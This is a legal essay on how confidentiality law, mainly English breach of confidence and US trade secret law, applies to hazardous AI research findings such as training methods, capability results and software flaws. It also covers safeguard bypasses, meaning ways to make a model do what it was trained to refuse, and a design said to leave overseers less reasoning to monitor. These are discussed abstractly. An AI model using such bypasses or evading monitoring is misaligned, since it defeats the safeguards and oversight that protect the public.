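# Confidentiality Law and Hazardous AI Research Findings

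## Hazardous AI findings and the kinds of law that can keep them secret

Confidentiality law is the set of rules by which one person can stop another from using or revealing information. In England it goes back to the 1840s, when a court stopped a publisher from issuing a catalogue of private etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert. Most later cases concern trade information, such as engine designs, manufacturing processes and customer lists. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They now hold research results that could do serious damage if they spread, a kind of information that few of those cases involved. It is far from obvious that the rules judges developed in those cases can keep such results secret.

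A hazardous finding is a research result whose spread could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not it has commercial value. Much of confidentiality law protects information because of its value to its owner, but some dangerous results have no legitimate value to their owners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, uses the broader term "information hazards" for any information that may be harmful to share.

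Most hazardous AI findings resemble one of four examples. The first is a training method that gets more capability from the same computing power, or a model design that adds capability while hiding more of the model's reasoning. The second is a safeguard bypass, a technique for making a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The third is a capability result, a test showing that a model can help with a dangerous task, together with the procedure that drew out the ability. The fourth is a software flaw that a model found in another company's product.

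| Finding | Commercial value | Who suffers if it spreads | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | High, as a lead over rivals | The public, through stronger or less transparent models elsewhere | The lab's research staff |
| Safeguard bypass | Almost none to the lab | Victims of whatever the model then helps to do | Anyone who discovers it, including customers |
| Capability result | Mixed: useful to rivals, awkward for the lab | Possible victims of the dangerous task | The lab, outside testers, government institutes |
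| Software flaw | A bounty for the finder; much more for the product's maker | The product's users | Whoever ran the model, then the maker |

Labs guard training methods most closely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after an inquiry into a leak, and it counts its model designs among its best-kept secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the design at issue lets a model think for longer before it writes down each piece of its reasoning. That seems to make the model more capable, and it may leave human overseers with less to read. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the press account of the design confused, but Hindustan Times reports that he also worried about setting off an industry-wide race towards models that nobody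 can monitor. The danger is that other labs will copy the design, and those most likely to do so are the competitors who would pay for the secret.

A developer can therefore have both commercial and protective reasons for secrecy. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, access close to that of its own risk teams but excluded model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The next month METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the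 details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A court applying trade secret law would consider only the commercial reason, but an order made on that ground would also guard against others using the details to speed up their own work.

The overlap disappears with a safeguard bypass. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, divides hazardous information about AI into techniques that get past safeguards and "capability keys", which draw unexpected abilities from a model without much more computing power. A lab's only use for a way past its own safeguards is to close it. It can do that on a model that runs on its own servers, but if people have already downloaded the model, the fix may never reach their copies, and there is no clear point at which the danger ends.

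Capability results are harder to classify, because even a harmless-looking test score may be useful to others. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results can steer competitors or malicious actors towards lines of research they would not have thought promising. The procedure used to produce the score is more sensitive than the score itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A lab may also want to hide a capability result just because it looks bad.

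Unlike the other three findings, a software flaw has to be disclosed to someone outside, because the product's maker cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. Secrecy therefore needs to be selective and short. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Independent researchers, who sell flaws to companies through bounty schemes, shifted towards the code of firms outside the group. Flaws therefore have a market price, and the person who holds one often has no connection with the people it puts at risk.

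### Why the question arises now

Scientists have limited the spread of dangerous work before. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments. It argues that AI changes the problem because AI systems that do science may produce new knowledge too fast for anyone to withdraw a dangerous result. Scientists, funders and journals also made most of the decisions about H5N1, whereas much frontier AI research happens inside companies, where the employer's legal rights matter more than a journal's policy.

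The information is also hard to keep secret. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model, are often small pieces of knowledge. An employee can remember one without copying a file. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight high-end chips provide. Someone who learns of a method can therefore start testing it with modest equipment, although many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, where testing takes far more computing capacity. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the field of securing algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped.

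Legal protection matters more when technical security is weak. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets. They leave open which legal precedents would support such restrictions, how strong existing barriers to corporate espionage are, and what anyone can do after a release.

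### Three sources of a duty of secrecy

A person can owe a duty of secrecy under an agreement, under a statute, or in equity, where the circumstances bind their conscience.

A contract is the simplest legal way to keep a hazardous finding secret. Within the limits set by employment and whistleblowing law, an employment contract or non-disclosure agreement can cover even findings with no market value, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. But a contract binds only the people who made it. A journalist who receives a leaked finding and has no agreement with the lab is a third party, so the contract doesn't bind them.

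Equity, a body of English judge-made rules based on conscience, can impose a duty of secrecy without any agreement. The duty is enforced through a claim for breach of confidence, and English courts still use the test for it that Megarry (1969) gave in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*. *Vestergaard v Bestnet* (2013) shows a limit to the duty. A maker of mosquito nets sued a former employee, Mrs Sig, over a competing net that her new companies had developed with the maker's trade secrets. The UK Supreme Court found for Mrs Sig because she had never acquired the secrets herself and did not know, until the case was under way, that the product depended on them. As UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) summarises the rule, the recipient must have agreed or know that the information is confidential, or must take part in something they know involves its misuse.

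A statute can bind people who never promised secrecy and, unlike contract and equity, can make the disclosure itself a crime. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act introduced criminal penalties for misappropriating trade secrets, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). English law has no general offence of this kind outside cases that involve a foreign power. However, a statute protects only information that fits its definition. Under US law, a trade secret must have economic value to its holder because the public does not know it. The training method easily meets this condition, but the safeguard bypass may well fail it.

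The civil remedies are an injunction, damages and an account of profits. An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, and anyone who defies it risks prison for contempt of court. An interim injunction lasts until trial. Damages compensate the claimant for loss. An account of profits makes the defendant hand over what they gained. It is an ordinary remedy for breach of confidence, but English courts grant it for breach of contract only in exceptional cases.

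Money remedies are poorly suited to hazardous findings. Someone who posts a bypass online for free has no profit to hand over, and the lab's own loss is small beside the injury that strangers may suffer, for which the lab cannot claim. These remedies work better against a rival that sells a model built on a stolen training method. Of the three remedies, only an injunction can take effect before the harm occurs, and even partial success has some value. Kembery compares leaks with epidemics: if each person who learns a secret tells one other instead of five, the reduction in spread compounds, and a head start of a few hours may be enough to release a repair.

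### Private rights and public prohibitions

The claimant in *Coco* sought an order barring the company from making or selling certain machines "without the previous consent of the plaintiff". This routine phrase shows that the claim protects the claimant's own interest. Contract and breach of confidence create private rights, which the holder may enforce, waive or license. Unless a lab owes secrecy to somebody else, such as a business partner, neither contract nor equity gives anyone a claim to stop it from publishing its own training method in full, however dangerous the method is.

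Under a public prohibition, the state forbids disclosure regardless of the originator's wishes. Scher's two American examples are the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons design information by default (a doctrine nicknamed "born secret"), and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, but some prohibitions already affect AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who study how far a model helps with weapons development may unintentionally break national security laws or the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Many of these researchers test harmless substitute tasks instead.

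Federal prosecutors bring criminal trade secret cases in the US, but the offence depends on the owner having chosen to keep the information secret. Once the owner publishes it, it is no longer a trade secret.

A private right also lets its holder choose what to protect and why. A lab could use one contract clause to keep a bypass from criminals and an embarrassing capability result from the public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information in scientific publishing can likewise become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold. The committee would include an independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert, and its members would sign a public log. Private law has no equivalent, so the holder decides what to label confidential, and a judge examines the label only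 if somebody goes to court.

### The legal systems and the four questions

The law of England and Wales is the natural starting point because the *Coco* test comes from it and breach of confidence requires neither a contract nor a commercial secret. It also applies to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Most other frontier developers are American. US law relies more on contract and trade secret statutes, and US courts presume that a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. A 2016 directive set a common definition of a trade secret across the European Union, which the United Kingdom adopted before leaving the EU.

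How much a legal regime can do about a hazardous finding depends partly on what information it covers and whom it binds. Breach of confidence does not protect trivial or useless information, and trade secret statutes also exclude information with no economic value. A regime may bind an employee, an evaluator, or a third party, but secrecy law gives a lab no claim against a researcher elsewhere who works out the same training method independently. A patent would give the lab a claim, but patenting the method would make it public.

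The product's users have the most to lose from disclosure of the software flaw, but they usually have no right to sue for secrecy because the information was never theirs. Legal protection can also end before the danger does, or outlast it. A duty of confidence generally lapses once information enters the public domain, meaning that it has become so accessible that a court can no longer treat it as confidential. A bypass for a model that thousands of people have downloaded can stay dangerous for years after the last duty to keep it secret has ended. A software flaw, however, stops being dangerous when users install the repair, even if a contract still forbids anyone to mention it.

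## The three requirements of Coco v Clark

In 1968, in a dispute over a moped engine, Megarry listed what a claimant normally has to prove in a breach of confidence case. English judges had already been protecting confidences for more than a century, even where there was no contract. A lab that relied on equity to keep a hazardous finding secret would have to prove the same things.

### The moped engine

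Marco Paolo Coco began researching the market for a new moped in 1965, and by March 1967 an Italian firm had made the first batch of pistons to his design. In April he opened talks with A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd, which was interested in making the machine. Over three months he supplied drawings, information and a list of possible suppliers. The company proposed draft agreements, but nobody signed them. On 20 July 1967 its managing director told Coco that the transmission, a roller pressing on the rear tyre, was causing too much trouble and that the company would build a moped to its own design. In early 1968, advertisements for that moped, the Scamp, made Coco suspect that the engine was his. The company accepted, subject to further evidence, that he had designed the piston.

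Coco sued in May 1968 and asked for an interim injunction to stop Clark from making or selling the Scamp. As the parties had never concluded a contract, he had to rely on equity alone. Megarry said that such a claim normally needs three things. The information must "have the necessary quality of confidence about it", a phrase he took from the Court of Appeal's 1948 decision in *Saltman v Campbell*. The claimant must have imparted it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence. The defendant must have used it without permission, "to the detriment of the party communicating it".

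Coco easily showed that he had shared his information in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, since the talks were meant to lead to the company making a moped from his design. He had much more trouble showing that the engine contained anything confidential. Anyone could buy the Scamp's components on the open market, and the judge was still in "almost complete darkness" about how far the ideas were common in the trade. The balance of harm also weighed against an injunction. Coco had no moped in production and no known plans for one, while the company was selling about 200 Scamps a week and an injunction would have left 35 or 40 of its staff idle.

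Megarry therefore refused the injunction in return for undertakings (formal promises to the court) from the company. Until trial, it would report its output every month and pay a royalty of 5 shillings (25 pence) an engine into a joint bank account. It had offered Coco the same rate when the talks broke down. At 200 engines a week, the royalty came to about £50 a week.

Megarry reached this outcome because he thought the essence of the duty in commerce was probably "not using without paying, rather than of not using at all". He would be slow to forbid the use of information that both sides had expected to make money from. He left the point open for the trial and allowed that the duty might be stricter outside industry and commerce. Any lab relying on the case would need that reservation, because a royalty on a safeguard bypass would not protect anyone from its use. The reservation is harder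 to apply to the training method, which is an ordinary commercial secret. A defendant could quote Megarry and offer to pay for it, even though payment would not reduce the danger of its spread.

Megarry set out his list as a trial judge in a preliminary ruling. Lord Griffiths approved it in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, and the judge in a later dispute between the manufacturers JC Bamford and Manitou called it the clearest statement of the law, according to NIPC Law's *Use of Confidential Information Referred to in Court* (2023). Judges have since applied the list to tax schemes, stolen files and software. Applying it to hazardous AI findings requires reasoning by analogy.

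### The quality of confidence

In *Saltman*, Lord Greene said that information fails the requirement if it is "something which is public property and public knowledge". Lord Goff gave the usual modern definition of the public domain in the House of Lords' *Attorney General v Observer Ltd* (1990), which depends on how generally accessible the information has become.

Information can stay confidential under that definition even after many people have seen it, as the Court of Appeal's *Illiquidx Limited v Altana Wealth* (2026) shows. Illiquidx, a broker, had the idea of a fund that would buy cheap Venezuelan debt without breaching US sanctions. It sent a presentation to at least 17 potential investors, and during a joint venture with Altana and another firm the partners sent further material to about 200. After the venture collapsed, Altana launched its own fund and argued that the idea had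 been public all along. The trial judge disagreed because the senders had marked the main documents confidential, kept them off their websites and not intended them for competitors. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in July 2026. It also rejected the argument that information becomes public as soon as one other person is free to use it, and confirmed that the defendant has to prove that the information is public. Illiquidx was suing mainly on a non-disclosure agreement, but the court gave "public domain" in that agreement the meaning it has in equity.

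By the same reasoning, a training method can stay confidential even though hundreds of employees, an evaluator and a business partner know it, and perhaps even if a rival lab has found it independently. The Law Commission advises on law reform in England and Wales. Its report *Breach of Confidence* (1981) quotes a 1967 judgment in which Cross J treated secrecy as a matter of degree. He approved an American decision that had protected an industrial process although a German and a Dutch firm knew it completely.

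#### New things made from public parts

Much AI research recombines published techniques, so it matters whether a combination can be secret when its ingredients are not. Megarry thought it could, if someone's skill and ingenuity had made something new out of public material. *Complex tax structures can constitute confidential information* (Rees, 2023) describes a case about a tax structure built from public legislation. The judge held that the structure was confidential because devising it took time and considerable skill, even though there was a real possibility that others could have come up with something similar. In the Illiquidx case, the trial judge accepted that much or all of the underlying information could be found by anyone who looked, but it had been put together only in Illiquidx's documents. However, the partners were free to use Illiquidx's list of 38 bonds that could still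 be traded, because the US government had published the list online.

A lab could therefore claim confidentiality in a particular combination of methods, with the settings that make it work, but could not object to others discussing the individual methods. The same applies to a safeguard bypass assembled from well-known tricks. A finding can be protected even if it is short. Megarry remarked that the simpler an idea, the more likely it is to need protection, which helps a lab protect algorithmic secrets that an employee can remember.

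#### Facts that anyone could dig out

The software flaw and the capability result raise a different difficulty, since both are facts about a product that may be on public sale. In *Saltman*, the leather punches were on the market, but the drawings for making them remained confidential. Havers J applied the principle in 1962 to a tool for making swizzle sticks, holding that information is not available to the public if somebody would have to do work on the product to get it out. On that view, a flaw in widely used software is not public knowledge merely because the software is public, and neither is a dangerous ability that only skilled testing can draw out of a released model.

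But this protects the holder only against people who took the information from the holder, and people who work it out for themselves are in a much stronger position. *The Protection of Trade Secrets and Know-How* (Browne, 2015) discusses a 1999 case in which a firm took apart an encrypted coin-recognition device to learn how it worked. Jacob J thought that anyone who owned the machine was entitled to do that, although he would have held a thief of the same information liable. He did not need the point to decide the case, so it does not bind other judges. If he was right, a customer who discovers a safeguard bypass by experimenting with a model probably owes the lab no equitable duty to keep quiet, and the lab would have to rely on its terms of service.

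#### Useless information

Megarry said only that equity should not protect "trivial tittle-tattle". Lord Goff later said that the duty of confidence covers neither useless information nor trivia. A working safeguard bypass is not trivial, but a defendant might call it useless because its only use outside the lab is harmful. Lord Goff did not develop the point. The better reading is that "useless" means information that matters to nobody, since courts have protected secrets with no market value, including marital confidences in the Duchess of Argyll's case.

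#### Partial leaks

A holder who publishes part of a secret loses protection for that part. In *Mustad v Dosen* (1928), as the Law Commission recounts, a maker of fish hooks had described its process in a patent specification and then tried to stop others from disclosing it. The House of Lords refused because the secret no longer existed. Lord Buckmaster added that the result would have been different if the company had proved that its former employee knew ancillary secrets that were useful in making the machine but were not in the patent. Likewise, a lab that publishes the outline of a training method can still protect the details it left out.

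Leaks by outsiders are also often incomplete because few people see them. In the High Court's *XXX v Persons Unknown* (2022), hackers stole files from a company that worked on security-sensitive projects and demanded US$6.8 million. They then posted its information on the dark web, which ordinary browsers do not reach, and a few Twitter users drew attention to it. The company's lawyers got the tweets taken down. Cavanagh J held that the information was still confidential and granted a permanent injunction.

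That is generous to the claimant, and it points to a weakness in the test when the secret is dangerous. A judge measures how accessible information is to people in general, but the danger of a safeguard bypass depends on whether a few motivated people can get it, and they may be the people who visit obscure sites. A court could correctly find that the bypass was still confidential after most of those likely to misuse it had copied it.

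*Schering Chemicals v Falkman* (1981) went further and protected information that was already public. Schering, a drug company, hired Falkman to train its executives to respond to bad publicity about a pregnancy test called Primodos. Schering briefed one of the instructors, David Elstein, who later worked on a television documentary about the drug. The facts Schering gave him had already appeared in the press and on television. The Court of Appeal voted two to one to stop the broadcast until trial. Shaw LJ denied that confidentiality is "terminated or eroded by adventitious publicity", and Templeman LJ said that any other journalist could make the film so long as Elstein had no part in it. Lord Denning dissented. He agreed that Elstein could not use what Schering had told him, but thought he was free to collect the same facts from public sources, as Elstein said he had.

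If a consultant learns a lab's training method in confidence and rumours of it then reach the press, the majority's view would require the consultant to stay silent while everyone else talks. That silence could help the lab, since an insider who confirms that a rumoured method works saves rivals from having to find out for themselves. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on *Schering*, because the Law Commission criticised the decision within months, and Lord Goff later said that, as a general rule, confidentiality "can have no application" to information in the public domain.

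The narrower "springboard" doctrine, which dates from a 1959 case about portable buildings, bars a person who received information in confidence from using it to get a head start, even after the details have become public. Megarry approved of the principle but could not see how an honest person would obey it. He imagined someone who hears in confidence that a component should be made of aluminium instead of steel. That person might have found the answer alone in a week or a year, but cannot now forget it. A researcher who has learned in confidence which of several training approaches succeeded at another lab has the same problem.

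### Circumstances that create the obligation

Megarry proposed that a person owes a duty of confidence if any reasonable recipient would have realised that the information was being given in confidence. If someone shares commercially valuable information in a businesslike way for a common purpose, such as a joint venture, the recipient will find it hard to deny the duty. Megarry thought that if a bystander had suggested to Coco and the company that they agree to keep their talks confidential, they would have replied testily that the talks obviously were.

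The Law Commission noticed that Megarry J did not need so broad a test as the reasonable recipient, because the company would have owed a duty under a stricter one. His test was therefore persuasive rather than binding, but courts have still adopted it. In *Henderson & Jones Limited v Salica Investments Limited* (2025), Calver J in the High Court considered information that a business had disclosed during investment talks without a non-disclosure agreement. The defendants had to pay £2.15 million, according to Bristows' *No NDA no problem*.

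A speaker who has "blurted out in public" even the most valuable secret creates no duty of confidence. The holder's habits matter too. Laddie J observed in a 1997 case that if the parties treated technology as common knowledge, each could reasonably assume it was still common knowledge when one passed it to the other. A lab whose researchers discuss unpublished training methods at conferences and social events would weaken its case, even against the people it briefed formally.

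Who may owe a duty of confidence over a hazardous finding depends on who disclosed it to whom. When a lab tells a software maker about a flaw in the maker's product, their shared purpose is to repair it, and a reasonable engineer would realise that the details should not circulate before the repair is ready. Equity would probably bind the maker even without an agreement. Safeguard bypasses are often found by outsiders, who report them to the lab. The lab may then owe a duty to the outsider, but receiving the report gives it no right to silence them.

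A customer may ask a model an ordinary question and get back a dangerous answer or a flaw in another company's code. A reasonable customer would probably not think that the lab had imparted this in confidence. But a duty of confidence can cover even information that the defendant worked out alone. In *Cranleigh Precision Engineering v Bryant*, the managing director of a swimming-pool manufacturer had invented some special features of its pools himself. The court still stopped him from exploiting them, because he had worked them out while employed by the company. Labs would rely on that decision to protect training methods, which their own researchers usually invent.

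### Unauthorised use

Whether a use is unauthorised depends on the purpose for which the claimant gave the information. Coco supplied his designs for a joint venture, and the company had no permission to use anything confidential in them for its own moped. An evaluator who learns a capability result to assess a model's risks would not be authorised to use it to improve a rival's model.

The defendant need not have intended any wrong, since the Court of Appeal held in *Seager v Copydex* (1967) that a person can be liable for using confidential information unconsciously. Liability for carelessness is less clear. If an evaluator leaves a file on an unprotected server and someone else takes it, a contract will normally give the lab a claim against the evaluator for failing to look after the information. The Law Commission could find no clear answer where the duty rests on equity alone. This gap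 is significant for hazardous findings because a person who means no harm may still be careless with a file.

The courts have also widened the claim. The High Court held in *Weiss Technik v Davies* (2022) that former employees were liable if they had deliberately and secretly copied and stored their employer's confidential information for a competing business. Modiri's *Equitable Breach Of Confidence* quotes the judge's conclusion that the employer did not have to show any specific use of the material. On this basis, a lab could sue before any of its findings had spread if someone had downloaded its research files to help a competitor. The judge was dealing with a competing business, however, and the public interest defence affects whether someone who copies files to warn the public is also liable.

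### Detriment

Detriment is rarely hard to establish in commercial cases. Browne notes that once a court has found a duty and an unauthorised use, it will usually find detriment, because the defendant has gained an unfair advantage at the claimant's expense. A lab whose training method goes to a competitor fits this pattern.

Leaks of the other findings, such as a safeguard bypass, mainly harm people outside the lab. The lab may have to pay for repairs and may lose some customers. It could probably also point to its reputation, since Templeman LJ counted the prospect of renewed bad publicity as damage in *Schering*. These injuries may satisfy the detriment requirement, but they are not the main reason to keep the findings secret. A lab that relied on them would be asking for protection from embarrassment, which a defendant could call a poor reason for secrecy.

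The software flaw is an even harder case. If an employee leaks a flaw that the lab's model found in another company's product, the lab's own systems may be safe, and the loss falls on the product's maker and its users.

Megarry saw that requiring detriment to the person who communicated the information might be too narrow. He adopted this requirement, which he called the stricter form, but left open a wider form without detriment. His example was a claimant whom the information shows in a favourable light, but who wants to keep it secret because it would gravely injure a relation or friend. Such a claimant might have "substantial motives for seeking the aid of equity" and yet suffer no detriment.

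This passage is the closest the judgment comes to the position of a lab that wants to suppress a dangerous finding for other people's sake. The claimant in the example is protecting someone they know and care about, while the lab would be protecting strangers. It is not clear why that should count against the lab. If equity can act on a claimant's concern for one friend, the risk of serious injury to many people looks like a stronger reason. A defendant would answer that courts protect confidences because of the relationship between the parties, and that public safety is a matter for Parliament.

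The later authorities lean towards the wider form without settling the matter. In the House of Lords, Lord Goff also left the question open, saying that detriment would nearly always form part of the claimant's case but "may not always be necessary". The judge in *Weiss Technik* said that the employer did not have to prove loss or damage, and Modiri takes this to have clarified the law in claimants' favour. But the law firm Wiggin reports that the judge also found detriment, whatever the sum involved, because the former employees had diverted customers and used the employer's passwords, so the employer would have won on either view.

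*XXX v Persons Unknown* is more useful to a lab. Cavanagh J listed the third element of the claim simply as unauthorised use of the information. The stolen files were also dangerous in something like the way hazardous research findings are. The judge accepted that hostile states, organised criminals and terrorists might look for them if the company's name came out, and that "a very great deal of harm" might follow. He considered that danger in deciding to keep the company anonymous, but did not make it a condition of the claim. The hackers never appeared in court, though, so nobody argued that detriment was essential. The case shows that a private company can get an order protecting dangerous information, but it does not establish that a company with nothing of its own at stake could get one.

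#### When the claimant is the government

Unlike other claimants, the Crown, meaning the government, must show harm to the public when it sues to protect its secrets. Lord Goff said that publication must be to its detriment "in the sense that the public interest requires that it should not be published". The High Court had already taken this approach in a 1975 case about the disclosure of Cabinet discussions. The rule makes it harder for governments to win. In the *Observer* case, for example, the Crown could not keep newspapers from reporting a former intelligence officer's memoirs once the book was on sale abroad.

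The rule may suit the government well when a capability result is very dangerous. Suppose an employee of the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, threatened to publish a method for drawing out a model's ability to help with a weapon. The government would have to prove that publication would harm the public, which is the same danger that makes the finding hazardous. A lab holding the same result would rely first on its own interests and might never need to mention the danger.

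No decision settles whether a lab could rely on the government's version of detriment, which is injury to the public. Lord Goff remarked that if detriment could extend that far, everything depended on how widely the word was defined. That leaves room for a judge to count injury to the public as detriment to a private claimant who has taken responsibility for preventing it. The counterargument is that courts demand a public reason from the Crown because citizens are entitled to scrutinise their government, and this does not entitle a company to act as the public's guardian.

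In practice a lab can nearly always show some small detriment of its own, so the debate may affect the remedy more than whether the lab wins. If the judge considers only the lab's loss, damages may look sufficient, as 5 shillings an engine did in 1968. The case for an injunction is far stronger if the judge may also consider the people whom disclosure would put at risk.

### Who may sue, and who may release the secret

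Only a person to whom the defendant owes the duty of confidence can enforce it. *Fraser v Evans* (1969), which the Law Commission describes, concerned a public relations consultant who had written a report for the military government then ruling Greece. A copy reached *The Sunday Times*, and the consultant tried to stop the newspaper from publishing it. He had promised to keep the report secret, but the Greek government had made no such promise to him. Lord Denning held that only the Greek government could complain.

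The people most at risk from a hazardous finding therefore have no claim. The rule can also deny a claim to people much closer to the information. An evaluator who writes a report on a model's dangerous abilities is in the consultant's position if it owes secrecy to the lab and the lab owes it none. If the report leaked, the evaluator would have to persuade the lab to sue. A software maker could enforce secrecy about a flaw in its own product only if the lab that found the flaw, or whoever leaked it, owed the maker a duty of confidence.

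The right to sue can apparently pass to someone with no connection to the secret. The claimant in *Henderson & Jones* was a litigation funder, a business that finances lawsuits for profit, rather than the company that had disclosed its information to the investors. If a failed AI company's claims were sold in the same way, the buyer would want damages and would have little reason to care whether a dangerous method stayed secret.

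The person who can enforce a duty of confidence can also release the recipient from it. Shaw LJ said in *Schering* that the recipient must keep the confidence "unless the giver consents to relax it", and the giver does not have to consult anyone whom the release might endanger. A lab could, for instance, let an evaluator publish a safeguard bypass. If the lab publishes the bypass itself, then under *Mustad* the equitable duty generally ends for everyone, including employees and evaluators who would have preferred to keep the secret.

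A lab can also lose confidentiality without disclosing anything itself. If a rival independently discovers the same training method, both can treat it as confidential as long as both keep it secret. But the rival owes the first lab no duty of confidence and may publish at any time. After that, the first lab could hold people to secrecy only by contract, or for as long as a court thought those people still had a head start.

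## Employees and former employees

Most people who know a lab's hazardous findings work for the lab or used to. A researcher who helped make a finding cannot claim not to have known about it, as the former employee in *Vestergaard v Bestnet* successfully did. It is harder to settle what such a researcher still owes the lab after leaving, because they will still remember the finding.

### During employment

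Employment contracts in AI research usually forbid staff to disclose confidential information, and company policies add rules about who may see what and which channels they may use. A researcher who ignores those rules can be in breach even if no outsider learns anything.

English courts also read unwritten terms into the employment contract. One is the implied duty of confidence, which exists alongside any duty in equity, as Fieldfisher's *(Trail)finders keepers* notes. The widest is the duty of fidelity, which requires an employee to serve the employer's interests in good faith. In *Hivac v Park Royal* (1946), skilled workers at a maker of hearing-aid valves worked on Sundays for a competitor. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction to stop this, although nobody had shown that the workers had passed on a secret. A later judge, quoted in NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint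 of Trade* (2007), warned lawyers not to assume that information is secret just because an employee may not give it to a competitor.

A serving employee's duty to the lab is broad. Giving a safeguard bypass to an outsider without permission breaches it, whether or not the bypass has commercial value. But the duty protects only the lab, so staff who object when managers publish the bypass, or don't tell a product's maker about a software flaw, must rely on the rules on protected disclosures, which protect some reports of danger.

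The lab also owns most of what its researchers produce. Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, an invention belongs to the employer if the employee made it in the course of normal duties that could reasonably be expected to lead to one. The employer also normally owns the copyright in code and papers that staff write for their jobs. In California, contracts usually transfer inventions to the employer, but they cannot cover inventions unrelated to its business that employees make in their own time without its equipment or secrets. These rights determine who may patent a training method or sell the code. They do little to stop people talking about the method, because copyright protects the wording of a report and not its ideas, so a researcher can describe the method from memory without infringing copyright.

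### What a researcher may take away

The leading English case on former employees involved Faccenda Chicken, a company that sold fresh chickens. Its sales manager, Barry Fowler, had built up an operation in which ten salesmen drove refrigerated vans around butchers, supermarkets and caterers. He resigned, started a rival service and advertised for staff, and several of the company's salesmen joined him. According to vLex's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler* (1984), they knew each customer's address, usual order, delivery times and prices, and none of their contracts had a term about confidential information. The company sued Fowler, eight other former employees and the new business.

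Goulding J, the trial judge in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, divided what employees learn into three classes:

- Trivial or public information, which they may use at any time.
- Know-how, meaning confidential information that stays in an employee's head once learned and becomes part of their own skill. They may not use it elsewhere while the job lasts, but afterwards they may use it to compete.
- Specific trade secrets, which they may never use for anyone else, even if they have learned them by heart.

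The trial judge treated the sales information as know-how, and the company lost. It lost again in the Court of Appeal, which defined protected information more broadly. *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the appeal, shows that the judges included material that is not strictly a trade secret but is "of such a highly confidential nature" that it needs the same protection. They told courts to consider the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer impressed its confidentiality on the employee, and whether the information can easily be separated from other information the employee is free to use.

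The broader description matters for a safeguard bypass, which may have no market value. A judge could call a working bypass highly confidential because of what people might do with it, although the Court of Appeal was considering business information and no English court has ruled on the point. The exact wording of a bypass is also easy to separate from the researcher's other knowledge. Their general skill at getting round safeguards is know-how, which they are free to take to another lab. That lab will probably want it for testing its own defences.

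A capability result divides in a similar way. The score and the recorded test settings are distinct facts, but the tester's knack for getting a model to perform is part of their skill. The software flaw is also a distinct fact. The judges accepted that some information may stay secret only briefly, which fits a flaw that is waiting to be fixed.

The training method is the most awkward of the four. Secret manufacturing processes are a standard example of a trade secret, and Brightmine's *Protecting the employer's interests* adds chemical formulae and special methods of construction. A written recipe with its settings would easily fit these examples. But a researcher who has worked on the method for two years also knows which approaches failed, which small-scale successes did not carry over to a large model, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. A rival might value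 that experience as much as the recipe, and much of it is know-how. Many algorithmic secrets are also small. A lab can define a one-line idea precisely for a court, but the researcher can argue that any competent person with the same experience would have tried it.

In *Printers & Finishers v Holloway* (1965), a dispute over a flock-printing factory, Cross J's test was whether a person of ordinary honesty and intelligence would recognise the information as the old employer's property and not their own to use as they like. Most researchers would recognise an unpublished recipe as the lab's, but many would be unsure whether the lab also owns the knowledge that a particular idea does not work.

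An employee who copies information loses some of this freedom. *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* (1987) concerned a copied card index of customer contacts. A former employee could use know-how only to the extent that it was "inevitably carried away in the employee's head", so the defendant could not claim that freedom for names he had taken on cards. Deliberately memorising a list also breaches the duty of fidelity. A departing researcher who downloads a folder of experimental notes is therefore in a worse position than a colleague who remembers most of the contents.

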